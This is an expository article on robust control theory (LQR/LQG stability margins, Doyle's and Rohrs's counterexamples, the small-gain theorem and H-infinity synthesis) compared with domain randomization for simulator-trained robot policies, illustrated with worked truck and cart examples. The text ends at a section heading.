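# Robust control theory and domain randomization: from guaranteed stability margins to randomized simulation

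## Feedback, imperfect models and two ways to allow for error

An engineer's mathematical model of a machine is never exact, so robust control, a branch of control engineering, designs feedback controllers that work on every machine in a stated set. Domain randomization, a technique from robot learning, has much the same purpose. It trains a robot's control software in a simulator whose physical constants, such as masses and friction, change at random between training runs, in the hope that the real robot behaves like one of the simulated ones. Robust control took shape in the late 1970s and the 1980s, after critics pointed out that the optimal controllers of the day often tolerated very little model error. Domain randomization spread through robotics from about 2017. A robust controller comes with a proof that holds as long as the real machine is in the stated set. Domain randomization usually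 comes with no proof, but it applies to almost anything a computer can simulate.

### The feedback loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a satellite or a robot. The controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into commands. Caltech's *Cruise control* describes a controller that senses a car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and accelerates or decelerates the car. The new speed then becomes the next measurement, so the plant and controller keep acting on each other in a feedback loop, also called a closed loop.

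Feedback can compensate for much that a controller's designer doesn't know. When a car starts up a hill, its speed drops and the cruise controller opens the throttle without measuring the slope. The same simple controller can bring cars with masses from 1,000 to 3,000 kg to a new set speed within about five seconds. But feedback can also make a stable plant unstable. If a correction is too strong or comes too late, it overshoots, the next correction overshoots the other way, and the swings grow. A microphone held too close to its own loudspeaker howls for a similar reason.

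The standard simple model of a plant moves in discrete time steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds that describes the plant at step t, and u(t) is the command. The matrix A describes how the state changes without a command, and B describes how a command changes it. The simplest controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K, called the gain, so that u(t) = K x(t). Substituting this into the equation gives x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t). The closed loop is stable if the state decays to zero from any starting point, which happens exactly when the spectral radius of A + BK (the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues) is below 1.

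If we ignore air drag, we can describe the state of a truck on cruise control with one number, the error x, which is its speed minus the set speed. Let b be the change in speed that one unit of throttle produces in one step. If the controller sets the throttle to u = −kx, the error follows x(t+1) = (1 − bk) x(t), which is stable as long as bk is between 0 and 2. Suppose the engineer believes that b = 1 and picks k = 1.5. With b = 1, the error would halve at every step, switching sign each time. If b is really 1.4, 40 percent higher than the engineer believed, the same controller multiplies the error by −1.1 at every step, so the error grows by 10 percent per step.

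### Frequency response and stability margins

How far off can the model be before this happens? The classical answer uses sine waves. Feed a sine wave into a stable linear system, wait for it to settle, and the output is a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller than the input and usually late. The ratio of the two sizes is the gain at that frequency. The lateness, in degrees of a full cycle, is the phase lag. Gain and phase at all frequencies together make up the frequency response. (For a stable system with one input and one output, the highest gain at any frequency is the H-infinity norm, which gave the robust methods of the 1980s their name.)

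If we cut the feedback loop at one point and inject a sine wave there, the wave travels around the loop and returns to the cut. Normally the returning wave opposes the error, because the controller is designed to cancel it. A wave that returns half a cycle late, with 180 degrees of lag, adds to the error instead. If it also returns at its original size, the oscillation sustains itself once the loop is closed, and the loop is on the edge of instability.

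Stability margins measure how far a feedback loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain around the loop can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra phase lag that would make it unstable, and the delay margin is the extra delay, in seconds, that it can tolerate. For example, a loop made of three identical one-second lags in a row, with a total gain of 3 for very slow signals, has a gain margin of 2.67, a phase margin of about 42 degrees and a delay margin of 0.7 seconds. Engineers commonly aim for a gain margin of 2 to 5 and a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees.

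With b = 1 and k = 1.5, the truck's gain margin is only 2/1.5, or about 1.33. If the throttle acts one step late, the loop is stable only when bk is below 1. Here bk is 1.5, so a single step of delay makes the loop unstable.

Each of these margins holds only if nothing else changes, which is a weakness because real plants seldom differ from their models in only one way. Some loops stay stable under any realistic rise in gain alone, and under nearly 70 degrees of extra lag alone, but reach the edge of instability when about 12 percent more gain is combined with 20 degrees more lag.

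### Learning a policy in a simulator

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy receives the state, or sensor readings that partly reveal it, and outputs an action, which control engineers call a command. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a number that scores the step. For the truck, the reward could be minus the squared speed error. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit or a failure. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. The learning algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, to raise the expected return. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped, so minimizing cost and maximizing reward are the same kind of problem.

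Researchers train in simulation because real robots are slow, expensive and breakable. But a simulator is a model too, and a learning algorithm searches it thoroughly. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues warn in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that the learner can exploit features of the simulator that the real world lacks. They give the example of friction, which is hard to model. Simulators often underestimate it, so a policy trained in them may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

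### Two design problems

Write θ for the unknown numbers of the plant, such as its mass or the entries of A and B, and J(K, θ) for the cost of running controller K on the plant with those numbers. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, take J to be the long-run average of the squared state plus the squared command, each with a weight, so that large errors and violent commands both cost something. There are then two natural ways to choose K without knowing θ:

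Worst case: choose K to minimize the maximum of J(K, θ) over all θ in a set Θ.

Average case: choose K to minimize the mean of J(K, θ) over θ drawn from a distribution D.

Standard robust control solves the worst-case problem. The engineer specifies an uncertainty set Θ containing every plant that the real one might be, but need not say which of them are likely. If the real plant is in Θ, its cost cannot exceed the computed maximum. If that maximum is finite, the loop is also stable for every plant in the set, a property called robust stability. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, defends this approach against the charge of pessimism, arguing that it may be more practical to guarantee that a drone will not crash in gusts below 35 mph than to work out the full probability distribution of gusts.

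The drawback of robust control is conservatism, which means giving up performance to protect against plants that never occur. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that the method treats every member of its uncertainty set as a possible plant, so it is conservative to the extent that some members are impossible.

Domain randomization solves the average-case problem, or approximates a solution by sampling. The engineer has to supply a distribution, which specifies how much each plant counts as well as which plants are included. This approach gives weaker assurance than robust control because it concerns the mean over D, while the customer usually owns one particular plant. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, describe domain randomization as giving up the guarantees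 of robust control in exchange for simple implementation and good use of graphics processors.

The truck example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose the truck weighs 36 tonnes loaded and 12 tonnes empty. The same push changes its speed three times as much when it is empty, so we set b = 1 for the loaded truck and b = 3 for the empty one. Suppose also that random gusts of variance 1 disturb the speed at every step, and that we judge the controller only by its long-run mean squared speed error. This error is 1/(bk(2 − bk)), and its lowest possible value is 1.

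| Design | k | Cost loaded | Cost empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over both weights | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Average case, 99% loaded | 0.626 | 1.16 | 4.36 |
| Loaded truck only | 1 | 1 | infinite (unstable) |

The average-case design is about 10 percent better over the truck's whole working life, but more than three times as bad on the rare empty trips. The average is the sensible measure if a large speed error only wastes a little fuel, but probably not if it makes the truck hit the car in front. With either method, as the last row shows, an engineer who leaves the empty truck out of the set or distribution gets a controller under which the empty truck's speed error doubles at every step.

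The average-case problem gives some protection against instability. As Fujinami and colleagues note, the mean cost is infinite if there is any nonzero probability of drawing a plant that the controller fails to stabilize. In the truck example, this keeps k below 2/3. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) makes stability an explicit constraint, allowing only gains K for which A + BK has spectral radius below 1 for every plant that the distribution can produce. It has to assume that at least one such gain exists, which is true when the plants are similar enough.

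This protection depends on summing costs over an infinite time horizon. A training episode in a simulator ends after a fixed time, so a crash adds only a finite cost, and a rare enough crash can have almost no effect on the mean. This is one reason some researchers use risk-sensitive objectives, which give extra weight to bad outcomes.

### Noise, wrong numbers and missing physics

So far, "model error" has meant a wrong value of b. Real plants also differ from their models in other ways, and a method that handles one kind of error may not help with another.

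External noise enters the state equation as an added term:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Gusts of wind and bumps in the road are examples of w(t). Since w(t) does not depend on the state or the command, it cannot make a stable linear loop unstable. It only keeps pushing the state away from zero. Tedrake shows that if the noise has zero mean and is independent from step to step, the gain K that minimizes a quadratic cost is the same gain that is optimal without noise. An engineer who adds such noise to the model of a linear plant and optimizes again therefore gets the same controller, with no more tolerance for errors in A or B.

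Parametric uncertainty means that the equations have the correct form but some of their parameter values are wrong. For example, the mass might be 12 tonnes instead of 36, or the friction coefficient 0.4 instead of 0.6. These parameters multiply the state or the command, so errors in them can change whether the loop is stable.

Unmodeled dynamics are behavior of the real plant that the equations leave out. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of a motor that turns a flexible beam. Their nominal model, the single best guess with no allowance for error, treats the beam as rigid. A fast controller designed on that model performs very well in theory, but on the real beam its quick commands set off bending vibrations and the loop goes unstable. Dahleh and colleagues keep the rigid model rather than modeling the bending, and set a bound at each frequency on how far the real response may differ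 from it. They then choose a controller that keeps the loop stable for every response within the bound. This controller works, but it is much slower than the first.

A bound of this kind covers plants with any number of extra moving parts, including parts that nobody has thought of. But Dahleh and colleagues point out that when an engineer is unsure only about a mass, such a set greatly overestimates the range of plants that matter.

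A delayed throttle can destabilize the truck in the same way. With one step of delay, stability requires bk below 1. The worst-case gain of 0.5 gives bk = 1.5 on the empty truck, so the swings in speed grow by about 22 percent per step, compared with about 37 percent for the average-case gain. The worst-case proof was correct, but it covered only two weights and an instant throttle. Once someone has thought of the delay, the engineer can add it to the model as another unknown number, which turns it into parametric uncertainty.

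Robot simulators have all of these problems at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists physical parameters that are hard to determine, inaccurate contact models, and random effects that simulators either omit or reduce to simple Gaussian noise, without the correlations in space and time that real disturbances have. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a simulator with wrong parameters from one that lacks a mechanism. It identifies touch as a weak point because many tactile sensors rely on the deformation of a soft material, which simulators capture only roughly. Calibrating the interface fixes a delayed command, but a deformation that the simulator leaves out requires a better model. Drawing the friction coefficient from a wider range does not add the missing deformation, because it changes a number in the contact model and not the model's form.

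## 1960s to 1982: Optimal controllers without stability margins

From the early 1960s, the leading theory of controller design did not account for model error. The engineer specified a single nominal model and a cost function, and a computer found the controller that minimized the cost function on that model. Some of these optimal controllers had almost no stability margin.

### LQR and LQG

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) minimizes the long-run average of

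xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where the engineer picks the weights Q and R. For a linear plant, the optimal controller is a fixed gain, u = Kx, with

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The matrix P solves the Riccati equation:

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q

For the loaded truck (A = B = 1) with Q = R = 1, this gives P = 1.618 and K = −0.618.

LQR needs an exact measurement of every state, which few plants provide. Linear quadratic Gaussian control (LQG) works from noisy, partial measurements y = Cx + v instead. It adds a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state:

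x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L (y(t) − C x̂(t))

The first two terms run the model forward by one step. The last term corrects this prediction using the gap between the actual and predicted measurements. A second Riccati equation gives the filter gain L from the assumed strengths of the sensor noise v and the process noise w that disturbs the plant, so the filter makes smaller corrections when the sensors are noisier.

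The optimal LQG command is u = K x̂, with the same K as in LQR. The engineer can therefore compute K without considering the noise and L without considering the cost function, a result called the separation principle. According to Athans (1984), in *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124*, Gunckel and Franklin developed LQG in 1961, and Joseph and Tou did so independently the same year. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, attribute LQG's popularity to its automated procedure, which handles plants with many inputs and outputs with a reasonable amount of computation. They add that it was used for spacecraft and aircraft, for which good models were often available.

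### The Trident and F-8C studies

Michael Athans of MIT was a leading advocate of LQG. In 1973 he consulted on a controller of this family for the Trident submarine. Large disturbances drove one of the submarine's movable fins to its limit, and the submarine oscillated while the fin stayed there. The study is classified, but Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, report that the simulated submarine unexpectedly surfaced in moderately rough seas.

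When a fin reaches its limit, the effective gain drops. If the controller commands 30 degrees and the fin stops at 10, the gain is a third of what the engineer designed. Athans recalls realizing that nobody knew how large a change in gain such a controller could tolerate on a plant with several inputs. He started a research program to find out.

The second case was the F-8C Crusader, a fighter jet that NASA used to test digital flight control. Its dynamics changed drastically with speed and altitude, and NASA's guidelines ruled out sensors for airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. Athans, Greene and colleagues (1975), in *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft Using the Multiple Model Adaptive Control (MMAC) Method*, designed a separate LQG controller for each flight condition and ran several in parallel. Each controller's Kalman filter should make small prediction errors if its model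 fits the aircraft, so they used the errors to compute a probability for each model. The aircraft received the average of the controllers' commands, weighted by these probabilities.

In simulation, Athans and colleagues at first found the overall performance very good. But the probabilities often swung rapidly between two models, as Greene (1978) recounts in *An Analysis of the Multiple Model Adaptive Control Algorithm*. The real aircraft matched none of the models exactly, and the team had to add filters to slow the swings. Athans later wrote that the algorithm did "several strange things that we could not explain", even after two doctoral theses on it. Of the competing designs for the F-8C, only Honeywell's, which NASA's program monitor had labeled the most conservative, eventually flew successfully.

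Neither case shows that LQG itself was the cause. The Trident trouble began when a fin reached its limit, which no linear model includes, and the F-8C's oscillation arose in the scheme for weighting the controllers. However, the 1975 F-8C paper already noted that an LQG controller designed for one flight condition could make the aircraft unstable in another.

### What LQR guarantees

The first results of the new research were reassuring. If the state is measured exactly and the controller acts continuously instead of in steps, an LQR loop stays stable when the plant's gain falls by up to 50 percent or rises by any amount, or when the phase shifts by up to 60 degrees.

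With one input, all three numbers follow from a single inequality. Draw the sine wave that returns around the cut loop as an arrow from the origin, whose length is the gain and whose angle is the phase. Call the arrow's tip L(jω) at frequency ω. The point −1, a full-size wave half a cycle late, marks the edge of instability. Rudolf Kalman showed in the early 1960s that LQR keeps the tip at a distance of at least 1 from that point at every frequency:

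|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1

An arrow of length 1 from the origin whose tip is at least 1 away from −1 must point at least 60 degrees away from the direction of −1, because the origin, the tip and −1 form an equilateral triangle in the limiting case. The phase margin is therefore at least 60 degrees. The inequality also keeps the tip off the real axis between −2 and 0, so any crossing of the negative real axis is at −2 or beyond. The gain must fall by at least half to bring that crossing to −1, and raising the gain only moves it further away.

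Results for plants with several inputs took another decade. P. K. Wong, a student of Athans, proved in 1975 that every input channel has the same gain tolerance, even if the gains of all channels change at once. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the result to phase shifts of 60 degrees in each channel and to many nonlinear and time-varying changes in the plant.

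The guarantee weakens when the controller acts in discrete steps. According to *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* (Postlethwaite, 2000), the margins of a sampled controller approach the continuous ones only as sampling gets faster. In the truck example, which uses discrete steps, setting R = 1 gives a gain of 0.618 and keeps the loop stable for b up to 3.24, which happens to cover the empty truck at b = 3. With R close to zero, the gain is close to 1 and the loop stays stable only until b doubles.

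### Doyle's counterexample

The LQR results left open whether LQG has guaranteed margins too. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in a three-word abstract: "There are none." John Doyle was then a consultant at Honeywell, and his proof was a plant with two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

The number m is the plant's input gain. The designer believes that it is 1. Without control both states grow exponentially. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the process noise w has intensity σ, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. Solving the two Riccati equations gives the command u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter multiplies its correction by d for both states, where

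f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The plant and the filter have two states each, so the closed loop has four. Whether they decay depends on the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial, and the loop can be stable only if all the coefficients of that polynomial are positive. The constant coefficient is

1 + df − m·df

If m is exactly 1, the two large terms cancel and leave 1. If m exceeds 1 + 1/(df), the coefficient is negative and the loop is unstable. Larger weights make df larger, so the tolerable error shrinks toward zero:

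| q and σ | df | Rise in plant gain that makes the loop unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 | 5.6% |
| 60 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,135 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 10,408 | 0.01% |

Another coefficient, d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df, limits how far the gain can fall, and the allowable reduction also shrinks toward zero. Because f and d are always above 4, the loop never tolerates a gain increase of more than 6.25 percent, even with small weights. Engineers commonly want it to tolerate at least a doubling.

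Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, discretized the plant with a time step of 0.1 seconds and set both weights to 1,000. Their LQG loop is stable only while the plant's gain stays between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its assumed value, and it tolerates a phase shift of 0.070 degrees either way. A policy they trained on the same plant by reinforcement learning had margins nearly as thin.

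### How optimization uses up the margin

The separation principle depends on the Kalman filter having the right model. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. If the true input gain is m and the filter assumes 1, the error obeys

de/dt = (A − LC) e + (m − 1) B u + noise

The command drops out of the estimation error only when m = 1. Otherwise, each command adds to the error, which changes the next command, and neither Riccati equation includes this feedback path.

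Doyle's cost function makes the loop especially sensitive to this path. Its term q(x₁ + x₂)² is zero whenever x₂ = −x₁. When q is large, the optimal policy for the model drives the sum of the states to zero quickly, and the states themselves then decay very slowly, at a rate of about 1/√q. For q = 1,000, an error takes about 30 seconds to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). A small modeling error can turn such slow decay into growth.

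The optimizer computes the cost only at m = 1, so a controller that works only there scores as well as one that would also work at 0.5 or 2. If relying on an exact cancellation lowers the cost even slightly, the optimal controller will rely on it. MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) course notes describe a related tendency of LQG designs to cancel parts of the plant's dynamics with opposite terms in the controller, which makes the designs sensitive to errors in those dynamics. Muratore and colleagues warn of the same problem in policies that exploit a simulator.

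Control engineers commonly tried to reduce sensitivity by penalizing commands less or assuming more process noise. Doyle pointed out that in his example these changes destroy the margins. But the effect of more assumed noise depends on where it enters. If w acts only on x₂, where the command enters, assuming more of it helps. With q = 1 and σ = 1,000,000, the loop tolerates a sixfold rise in gain and has a phase margin of 51 degrees. Engineers turned this into a method called loop transfer recovery, in which the noise in the filter equations is a design setting and need not describe any real disturbance. H-infinity control later addressed model error more directly by including it in the design problem.

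Doyle's counterexample shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins, but it does not show that most of them are fragile. His plant is unstable and its noise enters in an unusual way, although he wrote that stable plants with equally small margins are easy to construct. He advised LQG designers to check the margins of each design, as classical engineers had done before them.

Doyle later wrote in *Robust and optimal control* (1996), a short history of the field, that the LQR guarantees "were of no practical value", and he called the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly". He left the argument for another paper, but his own 1978 plant suggests one. If both of its states are measured exactly, the LQR guarantee applies, and raising q from 1 to 1,000 improves the phase margin from 62 to 87 degrees. But it also makes the controller much faster, and the delay margin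 falls from 0.27 to 0.045 seconds. A slow actuator could therefore destabilize the second design even though its phase margin is larger. A margin that comes automatically with a design method doesn't account for how the particular plant is likely to differ from its model. Doyle's remark therefore supports stating the expected model error first and checking the design against it, which can still involve measuring margins.

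### The Rohrs counterexample

Adaptive control seemed to compensate for poor models, because an adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. By about 1980, several research groups had proved that the popular adaptive algorithms were stable under certain assumptions about the plant. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT then showed that the standard algorithms had what Safonov and Fan call "vanishingly small robustness", in papers published in 1980 and 1982.

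In the best-known version of the counterexample, the designer models the plant as a single one-second lag, 2/(s + 1). The real plant also contains a much faster component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which settles within a fraction of a second and looks negligible. Under simple feedback, the model is stable at any gain, but the real plant becomes unstable once the gain exceeds about 17.

The adaptive algorithm adjusts its gains as long as it detects an error. A small, persistent disturbance keeps the error from settling at zero, so the feedback gain can slowly rise past the limit. The designer's model doesn't include this limit, and nothing in the algorithm stops the gain from rising.

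The stability proofs were correct, but Athans concluded that real plants always violate the proofs' assumptions, because every plant has some fast dynamics or small delay that the model omits. By 1984 his group was trying to design an adaptive controller using an explicit bound on these omitted dynamics at each frequency.

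## 1966 to 1989: The small-gain theorem and H-infinity control

A bound on model error helps a designer only if the designer can check a controller against every plant the bound allows. The main tool for this, the small-gain theorem, dates from 1966, but for about a decade control theorists used it almost only on nonlinear systems. In the 1980s it became the basis of H-infinity control, in which the engineer states how large the model error may be at each frequency and a computer searches for a controller that keeps the loop stable for any error within those limits.

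### Model error as a set of plants

Substituting s = jω into a linear plant's transfer function P(s) gives its frequency response, a complex number whose magnitude is the gain at frequency ω (in radians per second) and whose angle is the phase. An integrator, whose output is the running total of its input, has P(s) = 1/s. Its gain falls as 1/ω, and its output lags a sinusoidal input by a quarter of a cycle at every frequency.

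Let P be the nominal model and P̃ the real plant. There are two common ways to write the difference between them:

Additive uncertainty: P̃ = P + WΔ

Multiplicative uncertainty: P̃ = (1 + WΔ)P

The engineer chooses the weight W(s). The block Δ(s) is unknown, except that it is stable and has a gain of at most 1 at every frequency, so its H-infinity norm is at most 1. In the multiplicative form, |W(jω)| is the largest possible relative error at frequency ω. If |W(jω)| is 0.1, the real response is within 10 percent of the model's. If it is above 1, the error can be larger than the modeled response, and the engineer does not know even the sign of the real response. Weights usually grow with frequency because models describe fast motions less accurately.

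Control engineers call this an unstructured uncertainty set, or a ball of plants. Like the bound on the flexible beam's response, it covers unmodeled dynamics of any order, because it limits only the size of Δ. Such errors are hard to express in a state-space model, because changing the entries of A and B never adds a state. *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial article on the engineer who did most to develop this approach, points out that the number of states in the model depends on these errors.

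In the Rohrs counterexample, the relative error is the neglected fast component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), minus 1. It is 13 percent at 1 radian per second, passes 100 percent at about 11 and peaks at 116 percent near 21. Any weight at least this large at every frequency covers the real plant, and the engineer can choose one without knowing what causes the error.

Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, suggest finding a weight experimentally by measuring the plant's frequency response several times, fitting a nominal model, and choosing a weight that exceeds every relative deviation in the data. This covers the measured behavior, but the plant may behave differently later, and they accept that some "leap of faith" always remains. Requiring Δ to be stable also restricts the multiplicative set to plants with the same unstable modes as the model.

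### The small-gain theorem

In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) looked for conditions on the parts of a feedback loop that guarantee the loop is stable, even when the parts are nonlinear or vary over time. The best-known result is the small-gain theorem, under which a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

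Gain here means the largest ratio of output size to input size, where the size of a signal is the square root of its energy, the integral of its square over time. For a stable linear system, this gain equals the H-infinity norm, so a norm of γ means the output has at most γ² times the energy of the input. With several inputs and outputs, the norm is the highest gain over all frequencies and all combinations of inputs.

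To see why the theorem holds, inject a signal of size 1 into the loop and let g be the product of the two gains. After one trip around the loop the signal has size at most g, after two trips at most g², and so on. The total is at most

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

which is finite when g is below 1. With g = 0.8, for example, the signal in the loop never exceeds five times the size of the injected one. In a nonlinear loop the separate trips do not simply add up, but the size E of the signal still satisfies E ≤ 1 + gE, which gives the same bound.

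The theorem ignores phase, so applying it directly to a plant and its controller is nearly useless. The plant 1/(s + 1) with a controller gain of c is stable for every positive c, but the theorem guarantees this only for c below 1, where the feedback accomplishes little. According to Safonov and Fan, most control engineers still saw the theorem in 1975 as "an exotic plaything for nonlinear system theorists". In 1976, Safonov and Athans used it to calculate stability margins, where it is much more useful because the phase of a model error is often unknown anyway.

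### A test for every plant in the ball

Suppose that a controller C stabilizes the nominal model P, and let L = PC be the response around the loop. Two transfer functions describe the closed loop:

S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L)

The sensitivity function S is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the output. The complementary sensitivity function T is the response of the output to the desired value, so it is close to 1 at frequencies where the output tracks that value closely.

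Now replace P with (1 + WΔ)P and regard the loop as two parts, Δ and everything else. A signal that leaves Δ returns to it multiplied by −WT. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable for every Δ in the ball if

|W(jω) T(jω)| < 1 at every frequency

or, in the usual notation, ‖WT‖∞ < 1. This means that T must stay below 1/|W|. Where the model may be more than 100 percent wrong, |T| has to be below 1, so the engineer has to give up accurate tracking there.

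This condition is also necessary. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, some Δ in the ball has a gain of 1 at that frequency and the phase needed for the loop to return a sine wave unchanged. The oscillation then sustains itself, so the controller fails on at least one plant in the set. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum credit the test to a 1981 paper by Doyle and Gunter Stein, and the first complete proof to Chen and Desoer in 1982. Doyle later described this necessity as the new element that robust control added to the small-gain methods of the 1960s. The test never rejects a controller that works on the whole ball, so any conservatism comes from the ball.

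For the Rohrs plant, the test is almost exact. With a fixed feedback gain k and a weight equal to the true error size, it guarantees stability up to k = 17.02, while the actual loop becomes unstable at 17.03. A designer who knew only the size of the neglected dynamics could have found the limit that the adaptive algorithm eventually crossed.

### An integrator with an unknown delay

For example, a cart's controller measures its position and commands a speed of c times the position error. The plant is 1/s, and a higher c corrects errors faster. The motor responds after an unknown delay of up to 0.05 seconds.

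A delay of τ seconds multiplies the response by e^(−jωτ), which rotates it by ωτ radians without changing its length. The relative error is |e^(−jωτ) − 1|, the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. This distance cannot exceed the arc between them, ωτ, so the error is at most 0.05ω and W(s) = 0.05s is a valid weight. The nominal loop has T = c/(s + c), so

|WT| = 0.05c · ω/√(ω² + c²)

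This is always below 0.05c and approaches that value at high frequencies. The test therefore guarantees stability for every c below 20.

We can find the exact limit from the phase. A sine wave returns at its original size when its frequency ω equals c. The integrator delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle, and the delay adds another cτ radians. The loop reaches the edge of instability when this added lag is also a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. With the longest delay, this happens at c = π/(2 × 0.05), or about 31.4. The guarantee is correct but excludes more than a third of the gains that would work.

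Most of the gap comes from the simple weight, 0.05ω. Replacing it with the largest error that a delay can cause at each frequency raises the guaranteed limit to just over 29.5. The rest of the gap arises because the ball also includes plants that are not delays.

With the original weight, the ball contains a plant that a gain of 25 fails to stabilize. One such plant has Δ = (s − 100)/(s + 100), whose gain is 1 at every frequency, and it makes the closed loop oscillate forever at 33.3 radians per second. At that frequency, the plant makes the wave an extra quarter cycle late, close to what a 0.05-second delay would do, but it also makes the wave a third larger, which a delay cannot do. An engineer who is certain that the only error is a delay can safely use a gain of 25. If a flexible mounting might also amplify some frequencies, the lower limit protects against instability.

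### H-infinity synthesis

The robust stability test checks a controller that someone has already designed. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, proposed instead to find the controller by minimizing ‖WS‖∞ over all controllers that stabilize the plant, where the weight W now represents how much disturbances matter at each frequency. The name H-infinity comes from the Hardy space H∞, a set of functions that includes the transfer functions of stable linear systems with bounded gain.

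Zames had two main objections to LQG. The first was that LQG minimizes the average response to noise with a known spectrum, but engineers often know only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio equipment, for instance, the disturbance may be one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz. The second was that LQG's quadratic norm is hard to estimate for systems in series. The H-infinity norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, which makes it easy to follow a model error around a loop.

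The weight is essential because without it, using no controller would be an optimal choice for any stable plant. Every real plant stops responding at high enough frequencies, so S approaches 1 there and its unweighted norm cannot be less than 1. A stable plant with no controller has S = 1 at every frequency, so it already achieves this minimum.

Researchers later generalized the problem to include any signals that the engineer wants to keep small. In the version that Apkarian and Noll (2017), in *The H∞ Control Problem is Solved*, describe, there are four groups of signals:

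- w: inputs from outside, such as disturbances, sensor noise and desired values
- z: outputs that should stay small, such as tracking errors and commands
- y: the measurements
- u: the commands

The task is to find a stabilizing controller from y to u that minimizes the H-infinity norm of the closed loop from w to z. The designer sets priorities with frequency-dependent weights. The weight on the tracking error is usually large at low frequencies, where the plant should track the reference signal. The weight on the commands is large at high frequencies, where control action would mostly amplify sensor noise and wear out the actuators.

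Robust stability can also be written as a bound on the norm of the map from w to z. If w is the output of Δ and z is its input, a norm below 1 guarantees stability for every Δ in the unit ball. An engineer can therefore optimize for disturbances and model error together, but using a single Δ for both is conservative, which led to the structured methods of mu-synthesis.

Doyle presented the first general solution in 1984, but it was hard to use. He recalls that it involved several Riccati equations of increasing size and often produced controllers with many states.

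### The two Riccati equations

Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the calculation to two Riccati equations of the same size as the plant model with its weights. In the basic case the plant is

dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u

The output z contains C₁x and u, and the measurement y is C₂x plus sensor noise, which counts as part of w. The engineer picks a target γ for the norm and solves

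AᵀX + XA + C₁ᵀC₁ + X(B₁B₁ᵀ/γ² − B₂B₂ᵀ)X = 0

AY + YAᵀ + B₁B₁ᵀ + Y(C₁ᵀC₁/γ² − C₂ᵀC₂)Y = 0

A controller with a norm below γ exists exactly when both equations have stabilizing solutions X and Y without negative eigenvalues, and the spectral radius of XY is below γ². The computer repeats the check for smaller and smaller γ until it fails. The resulting controller has as many states as the plant and weights combined. Apkarian and Noll consider this one reason practitioners, who prefer simpler controllers, were slow to adopt the method.

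When γ is very large, the terms with 1/γ² disappear and the equations become those of LQG. At smaller γ, these terms counteract the controller. B₂B₂ᵀ represents how the commands can affect the state, and B₁B₁ᵀ/γ² represents how the disturbance can.

The cart with a disturbance, dx/dt = w + u, shows the effect. Let z consist of x and u, and suppose first that the controller measures x exactly. The first equation gives X = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²). The controller is u = −Xx, so its gain is X, compared with 1 for LQR.

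| Design | Gain | Worst-case energy amplification | Average cost under random noise | Delay that destabilizes the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR (γ infinite) | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.57 s |
| γ = 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 0.94 s |
| γ = 1.05 | 3.28 | 1.09 | 1.79 | 0.48 s |

Lowering γ gives better protection against the worst disturbance, here a slow, steady push, but raises the average cost and makes the loop less tolerant of delay. An H-infinity controller is robust only to the errors that the engineer includes in the design problem. This problem included a disturbance but no model error, so the optimization reduced the delay margin, much as LQG does.

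If the position measurement is noisy, the second equation gives Y = X. Each equation on its own has a suitable solution for any γ above 1, but the condition on XY requires γ above √2, or about 1.41. LQG, where the separation principle holds, has no such coupling condition.

### A game against the disturbance

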